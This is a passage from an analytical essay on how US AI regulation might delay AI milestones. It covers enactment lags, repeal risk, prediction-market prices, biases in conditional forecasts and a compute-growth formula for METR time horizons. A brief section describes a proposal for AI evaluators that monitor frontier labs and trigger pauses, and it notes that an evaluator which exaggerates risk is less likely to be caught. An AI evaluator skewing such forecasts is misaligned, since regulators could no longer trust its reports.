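| January 20, 2029 | Inauguration | A new president can weaken enforcement and withdraw executive actions |

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, before any of the last three dates, so nearly all the probability of an 18-month law falls in futures where SAR arrives later than they forecast.

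### Repeal and reversal

If a rule has a yearly chance r of being struck down or repealed, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)^t. Take the illustrative law again and add a 10% yearly chance of reversal, counted from the day of enactment. A law enacted in month 6 has to last another 30 months to be in force at month 36, and its chance of doing so is 0.9^2.5, or about 77%. Averaging over all the possible enactment dates gives these weights:

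| Time to milestone | Weight without reversal | Weight with 10% yearly reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11% | 9% |
| 36 months | 28% | 22% |
| 60 months | 54% | 38% |

Accounting for reversal reduces the scenario's weight by less than a fifth for a milestone 24 months away and by nearly a third for one 60 months away, because a later milestone gives opponents more time to undo the rule.

The constant rate probably overstates this risk for near milestones. Congress and the president seldom repeal a law they have just passed, so most of the repeal risk comes after January 2029. Until then the courts are the larger threat, particularly to state laws. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force that targets California's laws, among others. A court can suspend a rule before it takes effect, and a long lag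 gives plaintiffs time to win a suspension.

Presidents can impose and withdraw restrictions much faster than Congress. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By July 6 the government had lifted the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video published with Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). A forecaster who gave that directive a 10% yearly chance of reversal would have been badly wrong, so forecasters need to estimate how likely executive actions are to survive over weeks or months.

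A rule can delay a milestone even if it is no longer in force when the milestone is reached. If a limit on training holds for a year and Congress then repeals it, companies have still lost much of that year's progress. A limit that starts a week before the milestone counts toward the scenario's weight but causes almost no delay. The simplest fix is to record when the rule starts and stops in each simulated future, so that the delay can depend on both dates.

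### What could take effect within a year

Jurkovic argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (November 13, 2026) that in many futures, avoiding catastrophe would require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. He names three routes that could work that fast: AI companies could slow down without government involvement, California could pass a law or issue an executive order, or the federal government could respond to a major incident. He includes the federal route only if, within six months, there is an incident about ten times as severe as a recent one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

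He doesn't assign probabilities to the routes, but the lags support his choice. Company decisions have almost no lag. Lau and colleagues report that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, and OpenAI suspended training runs for its strongest models. News items collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) report that in late November Anthropic delayed its next training run and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI called for a slower pace without committing to specific measures.

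Voluntary pacing by companies is not US policy, and a forecaster should give it a separate probability. Otherwise the forecaster may attribute to a law a delay that companies would have caused anyway. Voluntary pacing can also raise a law's weight by giving the law time to take effect. If companies pushed a milestone from 12 months away to 18, the weight of the illustrative law with a six-month lag would rise from 11% to 20%.

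California is slower than its place on Jurkovic's list suggests. Moses points out that the state's bills usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, after the date Lifland and colleagues expect for a SAR. The faster options are an urgency clause (which needs a two-thirds vote), a provision attached to the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. The governor can also veto a bill after it passes, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly.

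California is at least considering such a rule. In September, Newsom ordered officials to recommend policies on subjects such as embedded auditors and kill switches. According to Ben AI Safety (2026), in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, the recommendations that reached his office on November 18 included a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Newsom's term ends in January, so the next governor will probably make the decision. An executive order could come quickly, but it can't give the governor powers beyond those already in California law.

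Federal legislation is unlikely in the near term if it takes an AI disaster to prompt it. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If it did, there was a one-in-four chance that the event would come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031, or less than 2% in a typical six months. Congress might act after something less severe, though. The calls for legislation in September followed a researcher's resignation and a series of security breaches, all far less serious than the events in the survey. Congress can also act quickly in an emergency. The USA PATRIOT Act became law about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and ethanelasky suggests having an ambitious AI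 bill ready for a similar moment.

People also disagree about whether the federal government needs a new law to pace frontier AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the government could require companies to do so today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". A commenter on the group's blog objected that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long. The project's claim is mostly about how long a pacing scheme would take to set up once somebody has the authority, while the commenter is concerned with the time needed to get that authority. The June directive is some evidence that a president can find usable powers in existing law, but it restricted who could use finished models, not training or research inside Anthropic.

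### Published probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made one of the earliest explicit estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a forecasting contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and gave a 70% chance that regulation would not derail it before 2043. They expected governments to act once people saw computers that could think and talk and began to fear for their jobs. Their precedents for such action included nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s.

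The remaining 30% covers only regulation that pushes the milestone past 2043. It combines the chance of a rule with the size of its delay, so it is not quite a scenario weight. Because the milestone requires AI to be in wide use, the 30% also covers rules on deployment, which wouldn't move a SAR date.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the 30% a lot, and that advice applies to anyone using it for a milestone in 2027 or 2028. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 30% chance is less than 2% a year. But they also expected the odds of regulation to rise as AGI approached, so an even spread understates the chance in the last few years. Short timelines increase the pressure to regulate but leave less time to do it, and with an 18-month lag the lack of time probably matters more.

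More recent numbers come from surveys and betting markets. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Wave 9). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* records a crowd forecast about federal legislation in 2025. The betting exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket had markets on legislation in 2026. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. The Kalshi prices below come from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, and the Polymarket prices come from Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and *The market moved*.

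| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND crowd | December 5, 2025 | A federal law that "substantively regulates or authorizes regulation of" AI before January 1, 2026 | 1% |
| Kalshi | Undated | "a bill becomes law regulating AI by Jan 1, 2027" | 32% |
| Kalshi | June 3, 2026 | The same | 17% |
| Polymarket | May 11, 2026 | "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" | 30% |
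| Polymarket | Undated, after a one-day fall | The same | 23% |
| Expert panel, median | May 19 to June 10, 2026 | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |

The forecasts in the table that have dates were all made before the midterms and September's push for legislation. The market questions also end with 2026, so they don't cover the new Congress.

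The wording of the questions further limits the usefulness of these prediction markets. A law would qualify for Kalshi's question if it banned the creation of products that use large language models or limited how companies train them, but also if it only barred such products from certain uses, such as talking to customers, or restricted Americans' use of foreign ones. An executive order, a California law or a court injunction wouldn't count, although any of these could slow research sooner than an act of Congress. Polymarket's question relied on "consensus of credible reporting", which leaves room for disagreement about what counts as an AI safety bill.

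The panel's question is clearer, but it concerns restrictions on releasing models, and a single restriction by any of the three governments would satisfy it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government's June directive restricted access to two frontier models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to European Union powers due to take effect in August. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary.

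The panel's probability of no restriction falls from 75% in 2028 to 50% in 2030, which implies about an 18% chance of a restriction each year. That is close to the 20% in the illustrative example, but the panel's restriction is much easier to bring about than a US limit on training or internal research, which suggests a lower rate for such a limit. Events since June suggest a higher one. A range of 5 to 20% a year seems defensible, though the evidence for it is poor. With an 18-month lag, that range gives a weight of 7 to 28% for a milestone 36 months away. The weight is zero for a milestone 12 months away, because the lag is longer than that.

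### Thin markets

The market prices are less reliable than their precision suggests because so little money was traded. As of June 3, trading on the Kalshi market totaled $31 over the previous 24 hours and about $7,100 since it opened. Polymarket's price fell seven points in a day on a listed volume of $151.51. One person with a few hundred dollars might have set either price.

Even popular political markets have this problem. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races. In *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), it reports that 1% of accounts controlled 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. Its briefing *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) adds that 87% of the markets held less than $10,000, so a modest bet could move the odds. The Kalshi market on AI law also held less than $10,000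 in June.

Very low market prices are also unreliable because traders gain little by correcting them, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain in discussing bets on nuclear war. When a contract costs 5 cents, traders who think the event won't happen must put up $19 to win $1 from someone betting that it will. If the market takes a year to settle, they earn about 5%, which a savings account could pay without the risk. A market may therefore show 4 or 5% for something that almost certainly won't happen. This matters for a domestic pause, whose true probability over the next year may well be in that range.

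### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to reach their overall figure of 0.4%, including a 70% chance that regulation wouldn't interfere. They concede that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but respond that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Regulation has little effect on the result, because raising the 70% to 100% would increase the overall figure only to about 0.6%.

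A scenario weight is the product of fewer numbers, but a forecaster can make the same mistake by estimating each one separately. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 20% chance of happening. After an incident, Congress would have an 80% chance of passing a limit on research, and an agency would have a 90% chance of enforcing it in that political climate. Without an incident, the chances of passage and enforcement would be 10% and 40%.

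Averaged over the cases with and without an incident, the chance of enactment is 24% and the chance of enforcement is 50%. Multiplying these averages gives a weight of 12%, which is too low. Calculating each case separately and adding the results gives the correct weight, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 18%. The difference arises because most futures in which Congress passes the law also include an incident, which makes enforcement likely, so the chance of enforcement given enactment is 73% rather than 50%.

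On the other hand, a forecaster who applies the survival rate of ordinary technology laws to a research cap will probably set the weight too high, because companies have more reason to sue over a strict rule than a mild one. The date of the law and the date of the milestone are also linked, since rapid progress may cause the incidents that persuade Congress to act and also shortens the time before a SAR arrives. A forecaster who draws the two dates independently will put too few new laws in the futures where AI advances fastest.

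## Asking for forecasts conditional on a policy

Besides scenario weights, the calculation needs the chance of reaching the milestone in each scenario. One way to get it is to ask people for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For example, they could estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive if the United States limits AI research, and when it will arrive otherwise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building forecasts around such questions, partly because policymakers have tended to neglect forecasts that don't show how their decisions affect outcomes.

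The difference between the two answers looks like the effect of the policy. Often it isn't, and it can even have the wrong sign.

### Writing and scoring the question

The online forecasting platform Metaculus has a standard format, which *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains. A "parent" question supplies the condition and a "child" question supplies the outcome. Forecasters give the child's probability twice, once supposing that the answer to the parent is yes and once supposing that it is no. A pair about US policy might read:

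- Parent: On July 1, 2027, will a federal rule be in force that caps the compute used in a single training run?
- Child: Will an AI system that meets the definition of a SAR exist before January 1, 2029?

Both questions need dates, and Metaculus also asks for wording that lets readers agree afterwards on what happened. The parent is easy to word this way, but the child is hard because a SAR could work inside a company for months before outsiders heard of it. The question writer would have to appoint a judge or ask about something public instead, such as METR's time horizon. The parent must have a yes-or-no answer, but the child can also have a continuous range of answers, so forecasters can give a full distribution of arrival dates for each answer to the parent.

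Once the parent question's answer is known, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition failed and scores the other one normally. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 30% chance with the cap and 60% without it. No cap passes, and a SAR arrives in time. Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where lower is better. The 30% forecast doesn't affect the score, and wouldn't have at any other value. Conditional betting markets similarly return everyone's money if the condition fails.

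Conditional forecasts are scored only if their condition comes true, which is a serious drawback for unlikely policies. If a cap has a 5% chance of passing, forecasters expect the with-cap question to be scored one time in twenty, so they have little reason to work hard on the answer policymakers most want. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates being correct about the condition that comes true from being correct about those that don't, which nobody can observe.

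### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tried this approach on US policy at a two-day workshop with about 20 participants. Aldred (2023) reported the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*.

The organizers started from four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off, whether one system or many led, and how far companies and countries cooperated. In one, society had chosen to keep AI at roughly GPT-4's level. In another, an international body controlled the only superintelligence. The other two ended badly, one because companies handed more and more decisions to AI and the other because a secret project set off runaway self-improvement.

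Experts named and ranked the developments that would push the world toward each picture. For the 20 or so most important, they and the organizers identified relevant US policies and agreements between companies, then wrote forecasting questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster answered them. On average, five or six people answered each question. These are the median conditional forecasts:

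| Outcome | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025 | No moderate AI catastrophe before then | 10% |
| | A moderate AI catastrophe before then | 30% |
| Recursive self-improvement by AI agents | No API restrictions | 90% |
| | API restrictions | 67% |
| | API restrictions or export controls, or neither, but not both | 90% |
| | Both API restrictions and export controls | 60% |
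| More than 10 developers at the frontier in 2030 | No limits on training compute | 51% |
| | Limits on training compute | 68% |

A "moderate catastrophe" was a disaster that led a senior official of the US, UK, France, Russia or China to express concern publicly. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%. They thought such a warning could win support for policies that were politically impossible in 2023, so they tripled their odds of compute limits if one occurred. No US limit on training compute was in force by 2025, but that is unsurprising under either forecast, so it is weak evidence about which was better.

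An API lets other programs use a model. The proposed API restrictions would have stopped AI agents from calling models to improve the agents' own "wrappers", the software that turns a language model into an agent. This is a much narrower kind of self-improvement than automating AI research. The export controls would have made it illegal for anyone in the US to release powerful models openly.

Aldred concludes that making API restrictions more likely could have a high impact, but the medians don't support that conclusion well. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027 and the combination with export controls 5%, so five-sevenths of the futures with API restrictions also have export controls. If the chance of self-improvement is 67% with API restrictions and 60% with both policies, then with API restrictions alone it must be (0.67 − 5/7 × 0.60) ÷ 2/7, or about 85%, which is only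 slightly below the 90% without them. Export controls might account for most of the reduction, or a government that adopts both policies might also be doing other things that affect the chance. The medians might also be inconsistent with each other, since they come from only a handful of people.

Other answers suggest the same problem. The median estimate of how many developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI was 4, with an upper quartile of 7, yet participants thought it more likely than not that over 10 would be at the frontier in 2030. These answers are hard to reconcile, though the questions may refer to different dates. Participants also gave only a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after Aldred's article. One surprise like this is a reason for caution,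 though it doesn't prove that the panel is badly calibrated.

Aldred warns that the forecasts have only "low to moderate resilience". With five answers, the median is a single person's number. If the five were a random sample of a larger group, there would be a 94% chance that the group's true median lay between the lowest and highest answers, but only a 63% chance that it lay between the second-lowest and second-highest. The participants weren't a random sample, though. The workshop is reasonable evidence that informed people expected an incident to make US limits more likely, but it doesn't justify putting a 20-point increase into a timeline model.

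*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gathers a broader set of forecasts, from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. However, these forecasts are conditional on rapid AI progress, so they address its effects on the economy and can't help estimate how a law would affect AI progress.

### Choosing questions worth asking

Each condition adds to the forecasters' work, so it helps to know in advance which questions would be most informative. *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), tested a method for finding such questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability substantially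 and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Together, the events form a tree in which each link shows how much one event raises or lowers the probability of the next.

The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer.

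A simplified version of the measure scores a question by how far its answer is expected to move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 47% chance before 2028, based on a 10% chance that a strict cap is in force and forecasts of 20% with the cap and 50% without it. Learning that the cap exists would move the forecast by 27 points, and learning that it doesn't would move it by 3, so the expected change is 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 points. Suppose also that some new training method has an even chance of working, and that the forecast is 54% if it works and 40% if it doesn't. Either answer would move the forecast by 7 points, so the expected change is 7 points. The question about the training method is therefore more informative, even though the cap would move the forecast much more if it were in force.

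Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing platforms. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would resolve about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.13% for an existing question about compute restrictions.

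That low figure doesn't show that compute restrictions would have little effect on timelines. The tree was about extinction, and the eight superforecasters were fairly skeptical of the risk and made some of their estimates in under a minute. A restriction may also be a sign that AI has become dangerous as well as a way of making it safer, and these two influences could cancel out. As McCaslin and colleagues note, the links in a tree need not be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were. A tree about timelines would need the SAR or TED-AI date as its final outcome.

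### Using forecasts to trigger regulation

Conditional forecasts could also become part of the policy. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, a June 2026 paper by the economist Jason Abaluck, proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier company. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in frontier development. Work would resume after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

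Abaluck prefers conditional forecasts to rules that apply once a model has shown a dangerous ability, because the danger may arrive before anyone measures it. He wants the forecasts to be as precise as betting contracts, each stating a condition, outcome, deadline, location and causal role for the model. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

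He finds that the best AI forecasters now match the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters. He would therefore keep human forecasts alongside the automated ones and test the evaluators on frequent events, such as model releases, before relying on them. He does not set a threshold for a pause, but he thinks a more than 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action.

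In a timeline model, this rule would be grouped with the disclosure and testing duties until the trigger was reached, and would then become a domestic pause. The pause would start sooner in futures where AI advances faster.

The trigger also makes the most important forecasts impossible to check. If the evaluators put the risk of continuing at 12% and the regulator orders a pause, that forecast is never scored. If they put the risk at 2%, work continues and the forecast is eventually scored. An evaluator that exaggerates the danger is therefore less likely to be caught than one that understates it. Testing evaluators on frequent events, such as model releases, helps, but skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to predicting disasters.

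Abaluck wants the evaluators to use prices from betting markets, which would have a related problem if they canceled bets during a pause. Traders who thought the risk was above the threshold would gain little by betting that way, because if others came to agree, the pause would begin and everyone would get their stake back. The price would therefore tend to be too low. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, describes the reverse case, where canceling bets at low prices pushes the price up.

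Abaluck concedes that a decision-maker would benefit more from forecasts of how each possible regulation would change the risk. Those forecasts would depend heavily on the regulation's details, so he settles for a forecast that can show that some action is needed but not which action.

### Why the difference is not the policy's effect

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "fast" or "slow", and a rule would delay the milestone by exactly one year in either:

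| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone without the rule | 2028 | 2036 |
| Milestone with the rule | 2029 | 2037 |
| Chance that the rule passes | 60% | 10% |

The rule is more likely to pass in the fast world because rapid progress alarms people. Fast futures make up 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 6/7 of those in which the rule passes, so the mean date with the rule is 6/7 × 2029 + 1/7 × 2037 ≈ 2030.1. They make up only 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) = 4/13 of those in which it fails, so the mean date without the rule is 4/13 × 2028 + 9/13 × 2036 ≈ 2033.5.

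A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore give a date 3.4 years earlier with the rule than without it, even though the rule causes a one-year delay in every case. This happens because the rule is more likely to pass in the fast world, where AI arrives early enough to outweigh the delay. A legislator who read the 3.4 years as the rule's effect would wrongly conclude that restricting AI speeds it up.

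Treating a conditional forecast as an estimate of a policy's effect confuses correlation with causation. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives a Covid example. A forecaster who is sure that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by dynomight, writes the conditional forecast as P(A|B), the chance of A on learning that B has happened, whereas the policy's effect depends on P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if somebody makes B happen.

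In the Forecasting Research Institute's trees, the experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems first did serious harm, for example by freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting. Commenting on McCaslin and colleagues' summary, Aldred pointed out that such an event would be evidence of dangerous AI but might also prompt governments to reduce the risk. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of the institute's studies, with many of the same people, a different kind of warning involving deaths or major damage lowered the forecast risk.

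The bias can also exaggerate a delay. Suppose the illustrative law from the previous section, with its 18-month lag, has no effect on AI, and the milestone is equally likely to be 12 or 60 months away. The law can't be in force before the early milestone, but it has a 54% chance of being in force before the late one. If the question's condition is "the law takes effect before the milestone", the mean wait is 60 months when the condition is met and about 27 when it is not. The law appears to delay AI by almost three years, only because a late milestone leaves more time for the law to take effect. Epidemiologists call a similar error immortal time bias. Question writers can avoid this error by fixing an early date for the condition, before the milestone could plausibly arrive.

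A conditional forecast can mislead even when the rule is equally likely to pass in fast and slow worlds. Suppose a cap would delay a SAR by either 3 or 12 months, with equal probability, and Congress commissions a study and passes the cap only if the study finds that the delay would be 12 months. Forecasts conditional on passage will then reflect a 12-month delay, although the expected delay from imposing the cap without the study is 7.5 months. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* makes this point with a hypothetical law that a president signs only after learning that it will work well.

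Conditional forecasts are still suitable for calculating an all-things-considered date, because the formula that adds up the scenarios needs ordinary conditional probabilities, including whatever a law's passage reveals about the world. In the fast-and-slow example, the rule passes 35% of the time, and 0.35 × 2030.1 + 0.65 × 2033.5 gives a mean of about 2032.4. Adding the expected delay to the no-rule mean gives the same answer, 2032 + 0.35 × 1. The error is presenting the 3.4-year difference as the rule's effect to someone deciding whether to pass it.

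### Getting closer to the effect

One remedy is to add AI capability to the condition, so that forecasters compare worlds where AI was equally advanced when the rule passed. If everyone knew which world was fast, they would forecast 2029 with the rule and 2028 without it in the fast world, and 2037 and 2036 in the slow one, so both comparisons would show the true one-year delay. Forecasters can work with conditions of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make six years' progress in two years. Superforecasters gave it 8%, and forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

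Conditioning on an imperfect measure of capability leaves much of the bias in place. Suppose a benchmark correctly labels worlds as fast or slow 80% of the time. Suppose also that Congress responds to other evidence, so the rule still passes in 60% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones whatever the benchmark shows. Among worlds labeled fast, the mean date is 2029.3 with the rule and 2030.9 without it, so the rule still seems to bring AI forward by 1.6 years. Among worlds labeled slow, it seems to bring AI forward by 3 years.

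Conditioning on the benchmark would remove the bias completely only if Congress reacted to nothing else connected with the pace of AI. Forecasters also have to use the benchmark's level at or before enactment. A later reading might already reflect the law, in which case comparing futures with equal readings would hide part of the delay. Futures without the law have no enactment date, so the question needs a fixed comparison date for them. Each added condition makes it less likely that any particular forecast will be scored.

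Another solution is to use near-random variation in whether a policy passes. If a bill passes or fails the Senate by one vote, the worlds with and without the law should be much alike, and most of the remaining difference between them is the law's effect. The economist Robin Hanson worked out this idea for presidential races in *Conditional Close Election Markets*. He found that six of 57 elections had margins under 1%, so a bet that requires both a close result and a particular winner has roughly a 5% chance of counting.

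The chance of a close vote would be smaller for an AI bill, because the bill would first have to reach a vote. Party leaders also count votes in advance, so a narrow win may reflect their determination to pass the bill. A law that barely passes may be enforced less strictly and repealed sooner than one with broad support, so forecasters couldn't learn much from its effect about the effect of a broadly supported law.

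Deliberately randomizing some policy decisions would make conditional forecasts cleaner. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that an organization using conditional markets could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. Congress will not do that with AI law. A regulator could perhaps randomize something minor, such as the length of a review, but it would learn very little from about five frontier companies.

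Hanson and dynomight disagree about how much this matters. In an experiment Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, people bet on two coins. The first had a 60% chance of landing heads. The second had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organizer would reveal the second coin's type a day before betting closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Bettors paid more for the second coin, though it was slightly less likely to land heads, because they expected their money back if it was the type that always lands tails.

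Hanson replies that the distortion occurs only when new information arrives between the forecast and the decision. He proposes forecasting immediately before the decision and letting insiders take part. A company board could do this, but it would be much harder with a bill that Congress debates for months while officials who have seen unreleased models advise on it.

The remaining option is to ask for the policy's effect directly. Karger and colleagues have forecasters suppose that a policy starts immediately with everything else unchanged, and compare that forecast with one made without the policy. For AI, the question might be how much later a SAR would arrive if a cap on training runs began tomorrow. Forecasters then don't have to consider why Congress acted. However, a cap that starts tomorrow may have quite a different effect from one that starts after a long lag, when AI has advanced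 further.

Forecasts conditional on a policy usually can't be scored against reality, because the policy never happens. Karger and colleagues instead pay forecasters according to how close they come to the median of another group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to be careful and honest, forecasters do best by giving their true estimates. In a test on ten short-term questions with 1,284 online participants, this "reciprocal scoring" produced median forecasts about as accurate as those produced by scoring against real outcomes, and more accurate than those produced without scoring. It did slightly worse on a measure that used the participants' full range of estimates.

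The researchers then had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. That shows consistency more than accuracy, since both teams could read the same studies and share the same mistakes. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was nearly 379,000. They rated a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

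Covid forecasters could draw on epidemiological models and a few months of experience with lockdowns. There is no comparable record for caps on AI training, so anyone answering the direct question would need to calculate how losing compute slows research.

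## Calculating the delay from a change in compute

A cap on training runs, a ban on new data centers, a chip shortage and an investment slump can all leave AI companies with less computing power than they planned. A timeline model represents each of these as slower growth in compute and uses the same formula to convert it into months of delay. A forecaster can then judge whether a proposed law would delay AI more than an ordinary shortage would.

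Compute contributes to progress in two ways. Developers use training compute to build a particular model, and experiment compute to test new methods, usually at a smaller scale, before committing to a full training run.

### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the formula in a few steps. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which depends on training compute and software:

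Y = F(C × S)

C × S is effective compute, as before, and F is the function that converts it into a time horizon, Y. A second equation describes how research improves the software:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × X^λ

X is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because β is positive, a company that runs the same number of experiments every year gets a smaller percentage improvement each time. To keep its software improving at a steady rate, it has to keep increasing its experiment compute. In the long run the two rates settle into a fixed ratio:

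g_S = (λ/β) × g_X

Each g is a yearly growth rate, measured as the change in the natural logarithm. Adding the contribution of training compute gives the growth rate of the time horizon:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_X)

The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the software stays the same. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, this simplifies to

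g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The coefficient on g is constant, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. For OpenAI, the paper uses a γ of about 0.45 and a λ/β of about 0.95. With those values, doubling both training and experiment compute eventually raises the time horizon by about 85%, and the two contribute almost equally.

### The evidence for proportional growth

The result depends on γ staying constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did between 2019 and 2025, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate. If the returns to compute had been changing, steady growth in compute should not have produced steady growth in the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the compute series from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data.

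Two steady trends are weak evidence of cause and effect, since anything else that grew exponentially in those years would fit equally well. The paper therefore adds a test on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of training compute, so differences in their time horizons should mostly reflect compute. A single value of γ for both families explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data.

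The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it uses only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattens slightly at the top, which suggests that γ may fall as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

Some tenfold increases in time horizon are much easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 came from progress through that easier range, so a conversion rate based on those years may overstate how far a given amount of compute will extend the horizon now.

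### A seven-year delay, and why it may not apply

To produce a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising as before.

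An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. For an AI that completes week-long tasks half the time, the delay is only two years, because more of the progress happens before compute growth slows. If γ falls as models grow, that delay is also seven years.

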